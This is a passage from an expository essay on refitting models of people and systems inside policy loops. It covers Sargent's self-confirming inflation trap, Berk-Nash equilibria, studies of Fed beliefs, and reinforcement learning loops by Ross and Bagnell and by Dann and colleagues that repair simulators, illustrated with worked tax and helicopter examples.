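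People may also change their behavior as they get to know a policy, so data from their first encounter with it can go out of date. Koster and colleagues checked this in the common-pool game by having groups play three games in a row. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under M2 as players gained experience, but fell under the proportional rule, even though those players had received extra instructions on how to keep the field going. In simulations where games could continue, the field lasted 271 rounds on average under M1, but no person has played for nearly that long.

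Tacchetti and colleagues point out another weakness of using people as the reference. Players who know that researchers will train the next planner on their behaviour could play to influence it. A rich player in the investment game might lose some money now by refusing to contribute under any rule that pays the poor well, so that later planners learn to treat the rich more generously. The method has no safeguard against this. The anonymous players in these experiments had little reason to try it, since they played once for a few pounds, but taxpayers and companies would live under the policies their behaviour had shaped.

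## Inflation policy: a government that keeps refitting its model of the public

Retraining simulated players on people's behaviour removes an exploit by closing the difference between predicted and real results, but that difference can also close while the model stays wrong and the policy gets worse. In *The Conquest of American Inflation* (1999), Sargent studied a government that repeatedly fits a model of unemployment to recent data and chooses the inflation rate that looks best. The government is the planner, and its agent model is an assumption about how the public responds to inflation.

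### A trade-off that vanishes once people expect it

In Sargent's economy, inflation lowers unemployment only when it takes people by surprise:

U = U\* − θ(π − x) + noise.

Here U is the unemployment rate, π is inflation and x is the inflation people expect. U\* is average unemployment when people predict inflation correctly, and θ is the fall in unemployment for each point of surprise inflation. Surprise inflation can lower unemployment if, for example, firms and workers agree on wages in advance. An unexpected rise in prices then makes workers cheaper to employ, so firms hire more.

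The government sets a target for inflation, and actual inflation differs from it only by a small random error. People know how the government behaves, so they expect inflation to equal the target, and x stands for both the target and the expected inflation.

The government doesn't realize that expectations matter. It believes that

U = a + bπ + noise,

where a and b are numbers that it estimates by fitting a line to the data. It wants to minimize the average of U² + π². Under its model, and leaving out the noise, a target of x gives a loss of (a + bx)² + x². Setting the derivative to zero gives the best target:

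x = −ab / (1 + b²).

### How refitting leads to 5% inflation

Suppose the government holds its target at x for some years and refits the line to the data from those years. Inflation varied only because of random errors that nobody could foresee, so each extra point of inflation was a surprise that lowered unemployment by θ. The fitted slope is therefore b = −θ. The line also passes through the averages, which are inflation of x and unemployment of U\*, so a = U\* + θx.

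Putting these values into the formula for the best target gives the next one:

new target = θ(U\* + θx) / (1 + θ²).

The process stops changing when the new target equals the old one, which happens only at x = θU\*, where b = −θ and a = U\*(1 + θ²). It converges to this point from any starting point, because each round multiplies the distance from θU\* by θ²/(1 + θ²), which is less than one.

With Sargent's values of U\* = 5 and θ = 1, the new target is halfway between the old target and 5%. The table starts after some years of zero inflation, when the real loss was 25.

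| Round | Fitted model | Target chosen | Predicted unemployment | Real unemployment | Predicted loss | Real loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 − π | 2.5% | 2.5% | 5% | 12.5 | 31.3 |
| 2 | 7.5 − π | 3.75% | 3.75% | 5% | 28.1 | 39.1 |
| 3 | 8.75 − π | 4.375% | 4.375% | 5% | 38.3 | 44.1 |
| Limit | 10 − π | 5% | 5% | 5% | 50 | 50 |

The first target is an exploit, since it looks good only because the simulated public never comes to expect inflation. Each refit moves the line to match the latest result but, much like a point patch, keeps the assumption that caused the exploit. The value gap falls from 18.8 to 10.9 to 5.9 and finally to zero, which would suggest that the repairs are working, but the real loss doubles. The government ends up with 5% inflation and 5% unemployment, and unemployment would be the same if people expected zero inflation and got it.

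### Right about the policy in use, wrong about the others

The final model, U = 10 − π, passes every check that the government can make with its own data. It correctly predicts average unemployment, and it correctly predicts that unemployment will average 4.7% when inflation comes out at 5.3% by accident. But it is wrong about zero inflation, a policy that the government isn't using. It predicts unemployment of 10% and a loss of 100, twice the current loss. The true loss would be 25, but the government has no reason to try the policy and find out.

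Game theorists call this situation a self-confirming equilibrium. Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, define it as one where each player responds optimally to their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. Beliefs about the results of actions nobody takes can be wrong, because no player ever sees them contradicted. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, argue that a false belief of this kind also underlies the Lucas critique.

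The repair loop in the earlier tax example could stop too soon if the model happened to underestimate a good policy. In this example, the loop itself causes the underestimate. In round 1 the model correctly predicted 5% unemployment at zero inflation, but every later refit raised that prediction, until it was twice the true figure.

A more flexible model doesn't necessarily help. *Self-Confirming Equilibria*, a lecture on Sargent's book from the open-source teaching project QuantEcon, also let the government use the previous period's unemployment and inflation in its regression. From ten random starting points, the government's beliefs always converged to the same line, with zero weight on the added variables.

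The method of fitting does matter. If the government predicts inflation from unemployment and then solves the equation for unemployment, it settles at 10% inflation. In Sargent's example, random errors in inflation cause half of the variation in unemployment, and unrelated shocks cause the rest. The regression gives a slope of −0.5, which the government takes to mean that each point of inflation lowers unemployment by two points. In fact, each point lowers it by only one, and only when the inflation is unexpected. Unemployment still averages 5%, and each refit gives the same line.

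High inflation alone isn't evidence that a government's model is wrong. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that a government that knows the true equation can also end up at θU\*. If it chooses inflation after people have formed their expectations, it will always be tempted to inflate more than they expected, so they will expect high inflation from the start. Economists call this the Nash outcome. A better model of the public wouldn't solve this problem, because the government needs a way to keep a promise of zero inflation.

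### Chance escapes to low inflation

So far the government has had enough data to estimate its line exactly. *Escaping Nash Inflation* (Cho, Williams and Sargent, 2002) studies a government that updates its estimates every period and gradually discounts old data, as a forecaster might if the economy seemed to be changing. If each new observation gets a weight of 0.02, it loses half its influence after about 34 periods.

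On average, the updates pull the government towards 5% inflation. But suppose inflation overshoots a few times while unrelated shocks keep unemployment from falling. The trade-off now looks weaker, so the government lowers its target slightly. People expect the lower target, and unemployment stays near 5%. The recent data then contain both higher and lower inflation with about the same unemployment. This makes the trade-off look weaker still, so the government cuts its target again. The new observations have a large effect because inflation had barely varied before. The process stops when the government sees almost no trade-off and sets inflation near zero.

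The government has now found a good policy, and its model is less wrong about the effects of expected inflation, but neither improvement lasts. With the target steady again, only surprises move inflation, and surprises do lower unemployment. As the data from the escape lose influence on the fit, the fitted slope returns to −1 and inflation climbs back towards 5%.

QuantEcon's *Escaping Nash Inflation*, a lecture on Cho and colleagues' paper, simulated 400 governments at each of several discounting speeds. All started at 5% inflation.

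| Weight on each new observation | Average periods until first escape |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.05 | 28 |
| 0.02 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 174 |
| 0.005 | 406 |

Every government escaped, always towards low inflation. In a separate run of 20,000 periods with a weight of 0.02, the target was above 4% only a tenth of the time and averaged 2.47%. At these speeds the government seldom reaches its supposed resting point. The theory predicts that escapes become exponentially rarer as the weight approaches zero, but this has little effect at any of the weights in the table.

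Cho and colleagues also found that a government whose regression includes past inflation and unemployment escapes sooner. The extra variables are useless while inflation is steady, but once it moves, they help the government notice that a lasting change in inflation doesn't change unemployment. However, the pattern depends on the details of learning. *Impacts of Priors on Convergence and Escapes from Nash Inflation* (Sargent and Williams, 2005) showed that the speed and direction of escapes depend on how the government expects its coefficients to drift.

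### Did the Federal Reserve follow this path?

US inflation rose in the late 1960s and 1970s, then fell quickly in the early 1980s under Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker. This could be a slide into the trap followed by an escape. Sargent, Williams and Zha (2004) tested that idea in *Shocks and Government Beliefs*, using monthly data from 1960 to 2003. Each month, their simulated Fed updates a model of unemployment that leaves out expectations, then sets inflation with the aim of keeping unemployment low and inflation near 2%.

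The simulated Fed's choices followed actual inflation closely. The typical error one month ahead was 0.23 percentage points, compared with 0.36 for a standard statistical model with 13 months of lags. Its beliefs also changed at the right times. Through most of the 1970s, its model predicted that holding inflation at 2% would cause much higher unemployment, and in the early 1980s this predicted increase fell almost to zero. When Sargent and colleagues froze the beliefs at their January 1964 values, much of the inflation of the 1970s disappeared. With beliefs frozen at their December 1973 values, inflation stayed around 10%.

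This supports the claim that a changing, mistaken model drove policy, but not the story of a trap and an escape, which Sargent and colleagues themselves reject. They estimate that a one-point inflation surprise lowers unemployment by less than a thousandth of a point. Because θ is so small, the self-confirming inflation rate is 2.24%, barely above the 2% target. The Fed could not have been stuck in a high-inflation self-confirming equilibrium, because none existed. They attribute the rise in inflation to shocks that temporarily misled the Fed, which reacted strongly to recent data.

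The evidence is weakest on how strongly the Fed reacted. Sargent and colleagues chose the speed at which the Fed's beliefs could change so that its decisions would match actual inflation. When they instead estimated that speed from the unemployment data alone, the simulated Fed missed both inflation peaks of the 1970s. The original, faster speed also produced large swings in inflation when they ran the simulation forward from 2003. They point out that real Fed officials paid close attention to the latest figures, and that the Fed staff's own model changed considerably between 1996 and 2003. Still, because they inferred the Fed's beliefs from its decisions, those beliefs would tend to explain the decisions well.

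A better test would compare the simulated Fed's beliefs with what the real Fed wrote at the time. *The Great Inflation and the Greenbook* (Carboni and Ellison, 2009) uses the forecasts that Fed staff prepared for policy meetings. Critics had objected that the earlier estimates relied on unrealistic beliefs. Carboni and Ellison required their model to account for the staff forecasts as well as inflation, and found that changing beliefs could explain both. This makes the general account more credible, although the staff forecasts may differ from what the voting officials believed.

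Other economists think the Fed made a different mistake. According to Sargent's summary, Christina and David Romer think the Fed had accepted by 1970 that it couldn't permanently buy lower unemployment with inflation, but misjudged how low unemployment could go without raising inflation. Giorgio Primiceri's *Why Inflation Rose and Fell* estimates a model in which policymakers underestimated both this unemployment rate and the persistence of inflation. In that model the self-confirming equilibrium has low inflation, so policymakers eventually learn a good policy. The Romers' account implies that the Fed needed a better estimate of the unemployment rate it could sustain, while Sargent's implies that it needed to add expectations to its model.

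Sargent and Williams returned to the subject in 2025 to explain why the Fed was slow to raise interest rates when inflation surged in 2021. QuantEcon's *The Lost Conquest* presents their argument. A central bank that reacts firmly to inflation makes inflation fade quickly. If it then fits a model that ignores the effect of its own policy, it will conclude that inflation fades by itself, and it may wait too long when the next shock arrives.

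Rates recommended by a simulated Fed with such beliefs had a correlation of 0.95 with actual rates from 1991 to 2025. This is less impressive than it sounds, because each recommendation starts from the previous quarter's actual rate and is penalized for moving away from it. The simulation also stops updating beliefs in 2020 and 2021, because pandemic data were considered too unusual, and this helps delay the simulated Fed's response until 2022. A comparison within the simulation is more informative. With beliefs from 2000, when inflation seemed more persistent, the recommended rate rose above 4% before the real Fed had raised rates at all. Sargent and Williams acknowledge that government spending and debt may explain the episode instead.

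### When no version of the model fits

In the inflation example, one version of the government's model matches its data perfectly. Often none does. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extend the idea to players whose models may all be wrong. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium:

- each player's strategy is the best one given their belief;
- the belief contains only the versions of the player's model that come closest to the truth, given the data that the players' strategies generate.

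The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far each version of the model is from the truth. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's true probability to its probability under the model, with each outcome weighted by its true probability. It is zero if the model gets every probability right. Since the data depend on what the players do, a change of strategy can change which version fits best.

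Esponda and Pouzo prove that if players keep updating their beliefs by Bayes' rule and their behaviour settles down, it settles at a Berk-Nash equilibrium. But it may never settle. One of their examples is a monopolist who fits the wrong demand curve, and in a case that Yaw Nyarko studied in 1991, no single price is stable. When the players' models include the truth, the equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium if the data rule out all but one model, and a self-confirming equilibrium if several remain consistent with the data.

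In the earlier tax example, the analysts' model predicts that people work 1 − st of full time at tax rate t. Suppose the analysts repair the model after each new tax by refitting s to the hours people actually work, then set the tax at 1/(2s), the rate that maximizes predicted revenue. Starting with records from a 40% tax, they choose rates of 100%, 50%, 75%, 56% and 68%, and eventually settle at 62.5%.

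The government tries the best tax, 50%, in the second round and then abandons it. People work 0.667 of full time at that rate, which gives a slope of 0.667, and the refitted line predicts that a 75% tax would raise more. The loop ends at 62.5%, where predicted and real revenue are both 0.3125. The line fitted at that rate predicts revenue of only 0.300 at 50%, but the real figure is 0.333. There is no value gap at the end, but the government collects less than the 0.320 it collected before the loop began.

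### What deliberate experiments change

Cho and colleagues call the government's position an experimentation trap. The government would have to vary expected inflation to discover that expected inflation doesn't affect unemployment, but it would want to do so only if it already suspected there was no effect.

Suppose the government varies its inflation target at random and announces each target so that people expect it. These announced changes don't affect unemployment, so they flatten the fitted line. The random errors in Sargent's example have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If the announced changes have the same standard deviation, the slope settles at −0.5 instead of −1, and average inflation falls from 5% to 2.5%. If their standard deviation is 0.9 points, the slope is −0.1 and average inflation is 0.5%. In that case the loss, again leaving out the noise, falls from 50 to 26.1, compared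 with 25 under steady zero inflation. The experiments account for 0.8 of the 26.1.

The announcement is essential because if the government varies its target in secret, every change is a surprise. Unemployment then responds just as the wrong model predicts, and the slope stays at −1. A trial of a new policy can therefore strengthen a false belief if the trial ends before people adjust.

The government would still need to experiment after making the obvious structural repair, which is to add expected inflation to its model. As long as the target never changes, expected inflation is constant, so no regression can separate its effect from the intercept a, even if the equation is correct.

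Old data can partly replace new experiments. The first table assumes that the government refits only to data from its latest policy. If it had instead used equal numbers of years at zero and at 2.5% inflation, the slope would have been about −0.05 and the next target about 0.3%. *HCMD-zero*, the investment-game project, had the same advantage because it retrained its simulated players on data from every round so far. The advantage fades if the policy stays the same, because the varied years become an ever smaller share of the data. Sargent and colleagues note that a government that treats its coefficients as constant would still converge to the self-confirming equilibrium.

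Experiments work well here because a nearly flat line describes well how unemployment responds to expected inflation. They help the tax analysts much less. If the government applies rates 10 points above and below its target equally often, the refitted line still leads it to an average tax of about 62%. Esponda and Pouzo emphasize this case, where beliefs stay wrong despite persistent experimentation.

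But the experiments do expose the error, which was hidden when only one tax rate was in use because the line fit perfectly. At a 52% tax the line predicts 0.58 of full time and people work 0.64, while at 72% it predicts 0.42 and they work 0.38. Refitting the slope can't remove both errors, so an analyst has a reason to change the shape of the line.

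## Guarantees for the loop: a simulated helicopter and a game between simulator and policy

The tax analysts could see that their straight line was wrong only once they had data from several tax rates at once. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) builds a repair loop around this kind of mixed data and tests it on a simulated helicopter. The paper also proves a guarantee for the loop that holds even when every available model is wrong, although it weakens as the models get worse. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) turns the loop into a game in which one player looks for policies for which the simulator is inaccurate and the other repairs the simulator.

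Both works concern control problems, where a model predicts how a machine will move, but the mathematics also applies to simulated people. The *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, such as everyone's job and savings. The planner takes an *action*, such as changing a tax, and the model gives the probability of each possible next state. A *transition* consists of an observed state, the action taken and the state that followed.

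### Why fitting a model once can fail

The simplest way to use a model is to collect data, fit the model, find its best policy and stop. Ross and Bagnell call this Batch. Let J(π) be the real long-run cost of a policy π, where each further step into the future multiplies a cost by γ, a number slightly below 1. If π̂ is the planner's policy and π′ is any other policy, then

J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + Δ + ½[c(π̂) + c(π′)] · H · E.

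The terms are:

- Δ, how much more π̂ costs than π′ inside the model, which is zero or less if the planner found the model's best policy;
- E, the average error of the model's probabilities on the data, on a scale from 0 to 2;
- H = γC/(1 − γ)², where C is the difference between the highest and lowest cost of a single step. This converts errors about one step into errors about long-run cost;
- c(π), the mismatch factor. It compares how often π uses each state and action with how often they occur in the data, and takes the largest ratio.

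The factor c(π′) is unavoidable, because nobody can guarantee matching a policy that operates where there are no data. The problem is c(π̂), which can be arbitrarily large because π̂ is unknown until the model is fitted and planners tend to choose policies that visit states where data are scarce. Sampling all states and actions equally would bound c(π̂), but the bound grows with the number of states, and an economy has far too many states for it to be useful.

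An example adapted from the paper's appendix shows how bad this can get. A system starts in a normal state with a penalty of 1 per step. One action leads to a second state, where the controller can return to normal with a penalty of 1 or stay with no penalty. Each stay has a 1% chance of leading to a trap with a penalty of 100 per step forever. The data come from a policy that almost always returns, so they contain hardly any stays, and the fitted model predicts that staying is safe.

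The model's average error on these data is almost zero. With γ = 0.99, it predicts that staying forever will cost 1 in total, so the planner stays. The real expected cost of staying is about 4,926, compared with 100 for always returning.

### Half the data from the latest policy

Ross and Bagnell's loop collects new data in every round:

1. Start with any model and find its best policy.
2. Collect new transitions, half by running the current policy in the real system and half from a fixed *exploration distribution*, such as the situations and actions of a human expert.
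3. Refit the model to all the data collected so far.
4. Find the best policy for the new model and return to step 2.

At the end, the user either keeps the policy that did best in reality or picks one of the policies at random for each run.

Control engineers had long worked in roughly this way, but without a guarantee for cases where the model was wrong. The idea of pooling data came from imitation learning. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) studied programs that learn to copy an expert. A small mistake can take such a program into situations the expert never met, where it makes more mistakes. A program that errs once in 1,000 steps on the expert's path could make up to 10 mistakes in 100 steps on its own. The paper's method, DAgger, lets the program act, records what the expert would have done in the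 situations it reached, and retrains the program on all the data collected so far.

For the version with a model, Ross and Bagnell prove that

J(π̄) ≤ J(π′) + Δ + c(π′) · H · (B + R),

where π̄ is the random choice among all the policies and Δ is now an average over the rounds. B is the error of the best model in the class on the pooled data. R is the regret, explained below, which shrinks to zero as the rounds continue. The best policy in the sequence costs no more than π̄, so the bound covers it too.

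The factor c(π̂) disappears because the loop collects some of its data by running the planner's policy. The extra cost of that policy depends equally on the model's errors where the policy goes and where π′ would go. Batch measures errors in neither place, so it needs a mismatch factor for both. The loop measures the errors under the planner's policy directly and needs a factor only to infer those under π′ from the exploration data.

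Each model is fitted before its own policy has produced any data, so a good fit to the old data might not carry over to the new. The analysis addresses this using regret, the difference between the average error of the models used so far and that of the single model that would have done best in hindsight. Ross and colleagues define a no-regret method as one where this difference goes to zero, even if an opponent chooses the data. Refitting to all past data is a no-regret method for many common kinds of model. The regret typically falls in proportion to 1/√N after N rounds.

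### A good policy or a bad class of models

After enough rounds, either the loop has found a policy about as good as any that the exploration data cover well, or no model in the class has a low error on the pooled data. In the second case, Ross and Bagnell conclude that the user needs a better class of models. For an agent model, that means a structural repair. Batch has no such guarantee, since its model can fit the data well and still produce a terrible policy.

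The error has to be very low, though. Suppose the models in the trap example must be deterministic, so that each predicts a single next state. The loop runs the policy of always staying and records some falls into the trap. But staying is still safe 99% of the time, so the best deterministic model continues to predict that it's safe, and the policy never changes. The average error on the pooled data is only about 0.005. This is consistent with the theorem, because H is 990,000 here, and multiplying the two gives roughly the policy's actual extra cost. If the models can include probabilities, the loop corrects the policy once it has recorded enough stays to estimate the risk.

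The earlier tax example illustrates both outcomes for an agent model. Suppose the analysts keep their straight line but use this loop, adding as much data at the old 40% tax as at each new tax and fitting the slope by least squares.

| Round | Tax chosen | Real revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 54% | 0.332 |
| 3 | 59% | 0.323 |
| 4 | 62% | 0.315 |
| 5 | 63% | 0.309 |
| Limit | 67% | 0.295 |

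A government that keeps the latest policy ends up collecting less than the 0.320 it collected at the start. One that returns to its best policy collects 0.332, almost the maximum of 0.333. The theorem covers the best policy but not, in general, the last. Ross and Bagnell can relate the last policy to the average one only if the situations that successive policies produce converge. That wouldn't help here, because the average policy also approaches 67%.

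The pooled data show that the model class is wrong. In the limit, the fitted line predicts that people work 0.70 of full time at a 40% tax and 0.50 at 67%, but they work 0.80 and 0.44. By contrast, when the analysts refitted only to data from their latest policy, as in the section on inflation, the loop ended at a 62.5% tax with a line that fit those data perfectly.

This is why the exploration data must keep their share. In earlier versions of the method, engineers used an expert in the first round and then added data only from the learned policies. The expert's data became a shrinking fraction of the total, until a model could fit them badly and still have a low average error. Such a loop can settle on a poor policy because its model is wrong about a better one. Keeping half the data for exploration keeps this error visible in the average. In the tax example, it doesn't improve the final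 tax, which is slightly worse than 62.5%, but it does show the analysts that no straight line fits well enough.

*HCMD-zero*, the investment-game project, followed only part of this recipe. It pooled the data from every round but collected all its new data under the latest rule. It would have been closer to the loop with the guarantee if half the groups had played under a fixed set of other rules.

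### Hovering and flying in circles

Ross and Bagnell tested the loop on a helicopter simulator that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had used earlier. The simulated helicopter has four controls and a state made up of 21 numbers. The learned models were linear, so they could only approximate the simulator.

The first task was to hover for 20 seconds while random forces pushed the helicopter around. The second was a harder version in which the controls also took effect one step late. No model in the class could represent this delay, because each model received only the current state. The third was a nose-in funnel, a stunt in which the helicopter circles a vertical axis four times with its nose pointing at the axis.

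For hovering, the loop collected 100 transitions per round, over 50 rounds without the delay and 100 with it. For the funnel, it collected 500 transitions per round over 100 rounds. Batch received the same amount of data. The experiments used three sources of exploration data for both methods: random variations around the desired path, an expert controller, and the same expert with noise added to its controls. The results are averages over 20 repetitions.

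The loop did better than Batch with every source of exploration data on all three tasks. In each version of the hovering task, Batch learned to hover well with only one of the three sources, while the loop did so with all three. Abbeel and Ng's method, which used the expert only in the first round, improved at first and then levelled off, as expected from the argument about exploration data.

In the hovering task, the loop eventually beat the expert too. The expert controller was optimal for a linear approximation of the true dynamics around the hover point, but random forces kept pushing the helicopter away from that point. The loop fitted its linear model to the states the helicopter visited, where a different approximation worked better. A wrong model can therefore be good enough if its errors are small in the states the policy visits, which is encouraging for agent models.

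These experiments were easier than a test on people in some important ways. The "real" helicopter was a program, so the reference was exact, crashes did no damage, and every run could start over. During training for the hovering task, the researchers stopped a run when the helicopter strayed too far.

### When prediction error is the wrong target

In *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (2023), Vemula, Song and colleagues identify two weaknesses in this approach. One is that every round requires finding a new best policy, and the computation this takes can grow exponentially with how far ahead the planner must look. Ross and Bagnell had suggested starting each search from the previous policy, since the model often changes only slightly between rounds.

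The other weakness is that the loop scores a model by its prediction error, which counts harmless and harmful mistakes equally. Vemula and colleagues give an example where only the first decision matters. A model that is wrong only about that decision has a lower prediction error than a model that is right only about that decision, but only the second model leads to the right choice. A simulated economy could likewise predict millions of everyday purchases correctly and still be wrong about the few decisions that determine tax revenue.

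They address this by measuring how much each error changes the current policy's predicted long-run cost. They save computation by improving the policy only in situations from the exploration data, instead of solving the whole model again. They prove tighter bounds than Ross and Bagnell and report better results on simulated tasks with less computation.

### A game over the value gap

Weighting errors by their effect on the current policy still leaves a simulator open to the next policy. Dann and colleagues therefore judge a simulator by the policy that it misjudges most. Let V(π, M) be the long-run reward of policy π in the real world M, and V(π, M̂) its reward in the simulator M̂. The objective is

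min over M̂ of the max over π of |V(π, M) − V(π, M̂)|.

The policy player looks for the largest value gap, and the simulator player tries to minimize it. If the largest gap is ε, a planner that optimizes in the simulator loses at most 2ε compared with the best real policy, because it may overestimate its own choice by up to ε and underestimate the best policy by up to ε.

Because the objective counts gaps in both directions, it also covers errors that make a policy look worse than it is, which the ordinary repair loop misses. In an earlier version of the tax example, the loop stopped at a 50% tax, although a 60% tax would have raised 0.42. The repaired model predicted only 0.36 for the 60% tax. This was the model's largest error across all tax rates, so a policy player would have proposed the 60% tax, which the planner had overlooked.

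The objective can also help when every model is wrong. In the usual tax example, the straight line with the smallest worst-case gap has a slope of about 0.93. It underestimates revenue by 0.069 at a 41% tax and overestimates it by the same amount at 100%. The planner then chooses 54%, which actually raises 0.332. Dann and colleagues prove that in some environments a simulator chosen this way has a far smaller worst-case gap than one fitted to make the data as likely as possible. In their example, a television shows static in the background of a task, and an ordinary fit might waste a simple model's limited capacity on the static.

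But finding that line required knowing the real revenue at every tax rate, and a government that knew this would not need a simulation. The hard part is approximating the game with limited real observations.

### Making the game practical

The first theorem assumes that the policy player names a policy in each of T rounds. The simulator player responds with a simulator and pays a penalty for every real outcome to which it gave a low probability. Dann and colleagues prove that the average value gap over these rounds is at most

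K · √(½(B + R/T)), with K = γr/(1 − γ)^(3/2).

Here r is the highest possible reward per step, B is the average penalty of the best single simulator in hindsight, and R is the total regret. With a no-regret method, R/T goes to zero.

The bound is weak when the real world is random, because even a perfect simulator can't predict random outcomes. If every real step is as uncertain as a coin toss and γ = 0.9, the bound stays at about 53r, although no policy can earn more than 10r. The proof drops a term that measures this unavoidable uncertainty. Keeping the term leaves only the simulator's avoidable error, its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the real world, and the bound then goes to zero if the class of simulators includes one that matches the real world. Progress may still be slow, because in the general case halving the guaranteed gap takes 16 times as many rounds with this kind of penalty,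 compared with four times as many with a penalty that directly measures the distance between predicted and real probabilities.

It is rarely feasible to search every policy for the largest gap. Dann and colleagues instead train a critic, a neural network that learns to give higher scores to real next states than to simulated ones. The simulator learns to close the difference. The critic's score may change only gradually from one state to a similar one. With this limit, the best possible critic measures the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the simulated outcomes would have to move to match the real ones. If a person's real income next year is always $30,000 and the simulator always predicts $32,000, the distance is $2,000. The result is a second bound:

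largest value gap ≤ γ · L · κ · (m + n).

L measures how sharply a policy's long-run reward can change between similar states, m is the critic's remaining score difference, and n allows for an imperfect critic. The coverage constant κ limits how much more often any policy of interest could use a state-action pair than that pair appears in the data. It resembles Ross and Bagnell's mismatch factor but covers all the policies of interest at once. If the data miss a situation that one of these policies would reach, κ is infinite and the bound is useless.

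Good coverage requires data from the policies that would exploit the simulator, so someone has to find those policies first. Dann and colleagues do this by changing the reward. They keep the real world as it is, but reward a policy at each step by the size of the simulator's error there. The best policy for this new problem is the one that accumulates the most error, and they prove that

largest value gap ≤ γ · L · (the error this policy accumulates).

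This turns the search for the worst policy into an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, so standard algorithms apply. The proof works in only one direction, although the paper calls the relationship a duality. It shows that a large value gap requires a lot of accumulated error, but errors can also add up without creating a gap. For example, if simulated households buy the wrong brand of bread every week, the errors accumulate while tax revenue stays the same. The search may therefore use real trials on errors that don't matter.

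The full loop has four steps:

1. Run a data-collecting policy in the real world.
2. Train the critic to distinguish the recorded outcomes from simulated ones.
3. Train the simulator to close the difference.
4. Train the data-collecting policy to reach places where the critic finds large errors, then return to step 1.

A convergence theorem covers an idealized version of the loop. One player chooses the simulator, and the other chooses how often to sample each state and action, with a penalty for moving too far from a default distribution. If both use no-regret methods, their average choices approach a saddle point, where neither can gain by changing alone. After T rounds, the remaining possible gain is at most the sum of their regrets divided by T.

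The theorem requires the real world to stay the same throughout. The average of two allowed simulators must also be an allowed simulator, and the second player must be able to sample any combination of states and actions, including ones that no policy would produce. Both players must have vanishing regret, which standard theory doesn't ensure for neural networks. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the players reach an equilibrium, where the error may still be large if the class of simulators is poor.

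### What the experiments tested

In a first demonstration, Dann and colleagues simulated an agent that had to cross a square area through a narrow gap in a wall, where a strong wind pushed it down. The random initial data included too little from the gap to predict the wind. The critic found large errors in the gap, so the next rounds collected more data around it, and the final simulator reproduced the wind.

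They then used five robot-control tasks and deliberately under-represented the sensitive regions, such as contact with the ground or a joint at its limit, in the initial data. The table compares the prediction errors of a simulator fitted once to these data with those of one trained by their loop.

| Task | Sensitive regions: fitted once | Sensitive regions: loop | All regions: fitted once | All regions: loop |
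|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.178 | 0.081 | 0.055 | 0.076 |
| Reacher | 0.154 | 0.100 | 0.108 | 0.080 |
| Hopper | 0.140 | 0.075 | 0.100 | 0.068 |
| Swimmer | 0.383 | 0.205 | 0.282 | 0.184 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.235 | 0.135 | 0.232 | 0.134 |

The loop reduced errors in the sensitive regions by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2.2. On the pendulum, this made the simulator less accurate elsewhere, a trade the objective is meant to allow. But the comparison favours the loop, because only the loop could collect new data from regions the initial data covered poorly. A third simulator, fitted in the ordinary way to the same number of extra transitions chosen at random, would have shown how much of the gain came from choosing the data well.

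The next experiment is more informative for a repair loop. On four control tasks, both methods collected a million steps in the real environment. The researchers then trained a policy from scratch using only each finished simulator and ran it in the real environment. The policy trained in the loop's simulator came close to the best possible real performance on all four tasks, while the one trained in the baseline's simulator did not perform well on three.

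Unlike the stock market study, this one tested the repaired model by training a new planner on it. The new planner used the same learning algorithm as the policy that collected the data, so a different kind of planner might still find exploits. Still, the result is good evidence that the repairs did more than stop one particular policy from exploiting the model.

The improvement probably comes from the choice of data, because Dann and colleagues fitted the final simulator as a separate model on the loop's data, by likelihood, as they did for the baseline. The baseline collected data with a policy that sought only high real rewards, so it was unlikely to visit places where the simulator predicted a high reward but the real one was low. Ross and Bagnell's loop does visit such places, because it runs the policy that scores best in the current model. Dann and colleagues didn't compare their loop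 with Ross and Bagnell's, which would show whether searching for errors works better than running the policies the planner proposes.

They also found that the loop can overcorrect when training gives too much extra weight to newly collected data. On the Hopper task, raising the maximum weight from 3 to 10 increased the error in sensitive regions from 0.077 to 0.119 and made it vary much more between runs, though it was still below the 0.140 of the simulator fitted once.

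### Trying bad policies on a society

Both loops learn by running policies that may be bad, which a government can seldom risk. Dann and colleagues' loop is more demanding because it is designed to find situations that the simulator gets wrong. In their policy-training experiments, they also rewarded the data-collecting policy for doing the task well, which kept it away from pointless failures. This would make trials on people safer, but the data would give less protection against policies that perform badly.

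If no new trials are possible, Ross and Bagnell's loop becomes Batch, and the mismatch factor is again unlimited. The bound based on the critic still holds, with whatever coverage the existing data provide. The bound on accumulated error also holds, but nobody can calculate the error in situations without data. The convergence theorem no longer applies, because it requires a player who can choose what to sample. Dann and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the most useful parts of a fixed dataset, but haven't tested this.

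A compromise is to move in small steps, as described earlier, and let the planner choose only among policies the government is willing to try. Ross and Bagnell's guarantee still holds, but only relative to those policies.

### When people change their behaviour

The theorems also assume that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. People break this assumption when they learn what to expect, as they did in the inflation example. Including people's expectations in the state would solve the problem in principle, but the government would have to measure them.

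If behaviour drifts in a way that the state doesn't capture, the regret bounds are weaker but still hold, because a no-regret guarantee doesn't depend on where the data come from. As long as people behave consistently within each round, there is still a limit on how much worse the policies did on average than a fixed alternative. But B is now the error of the best single model for behaviour that kept changing, so it may be large.

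The guarantee about the best policy in the sequence no longer holds, because a tax that worked well ten years ago may not work now. The convergence theorem no longer applies either, because its proof requires the players to face the same game in every round. Drift is a serious problem because each round takes so long. The shortest helicopter experiment used 50 rounds, which would take 50 years with one tax change per year.

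### When no model is good enough

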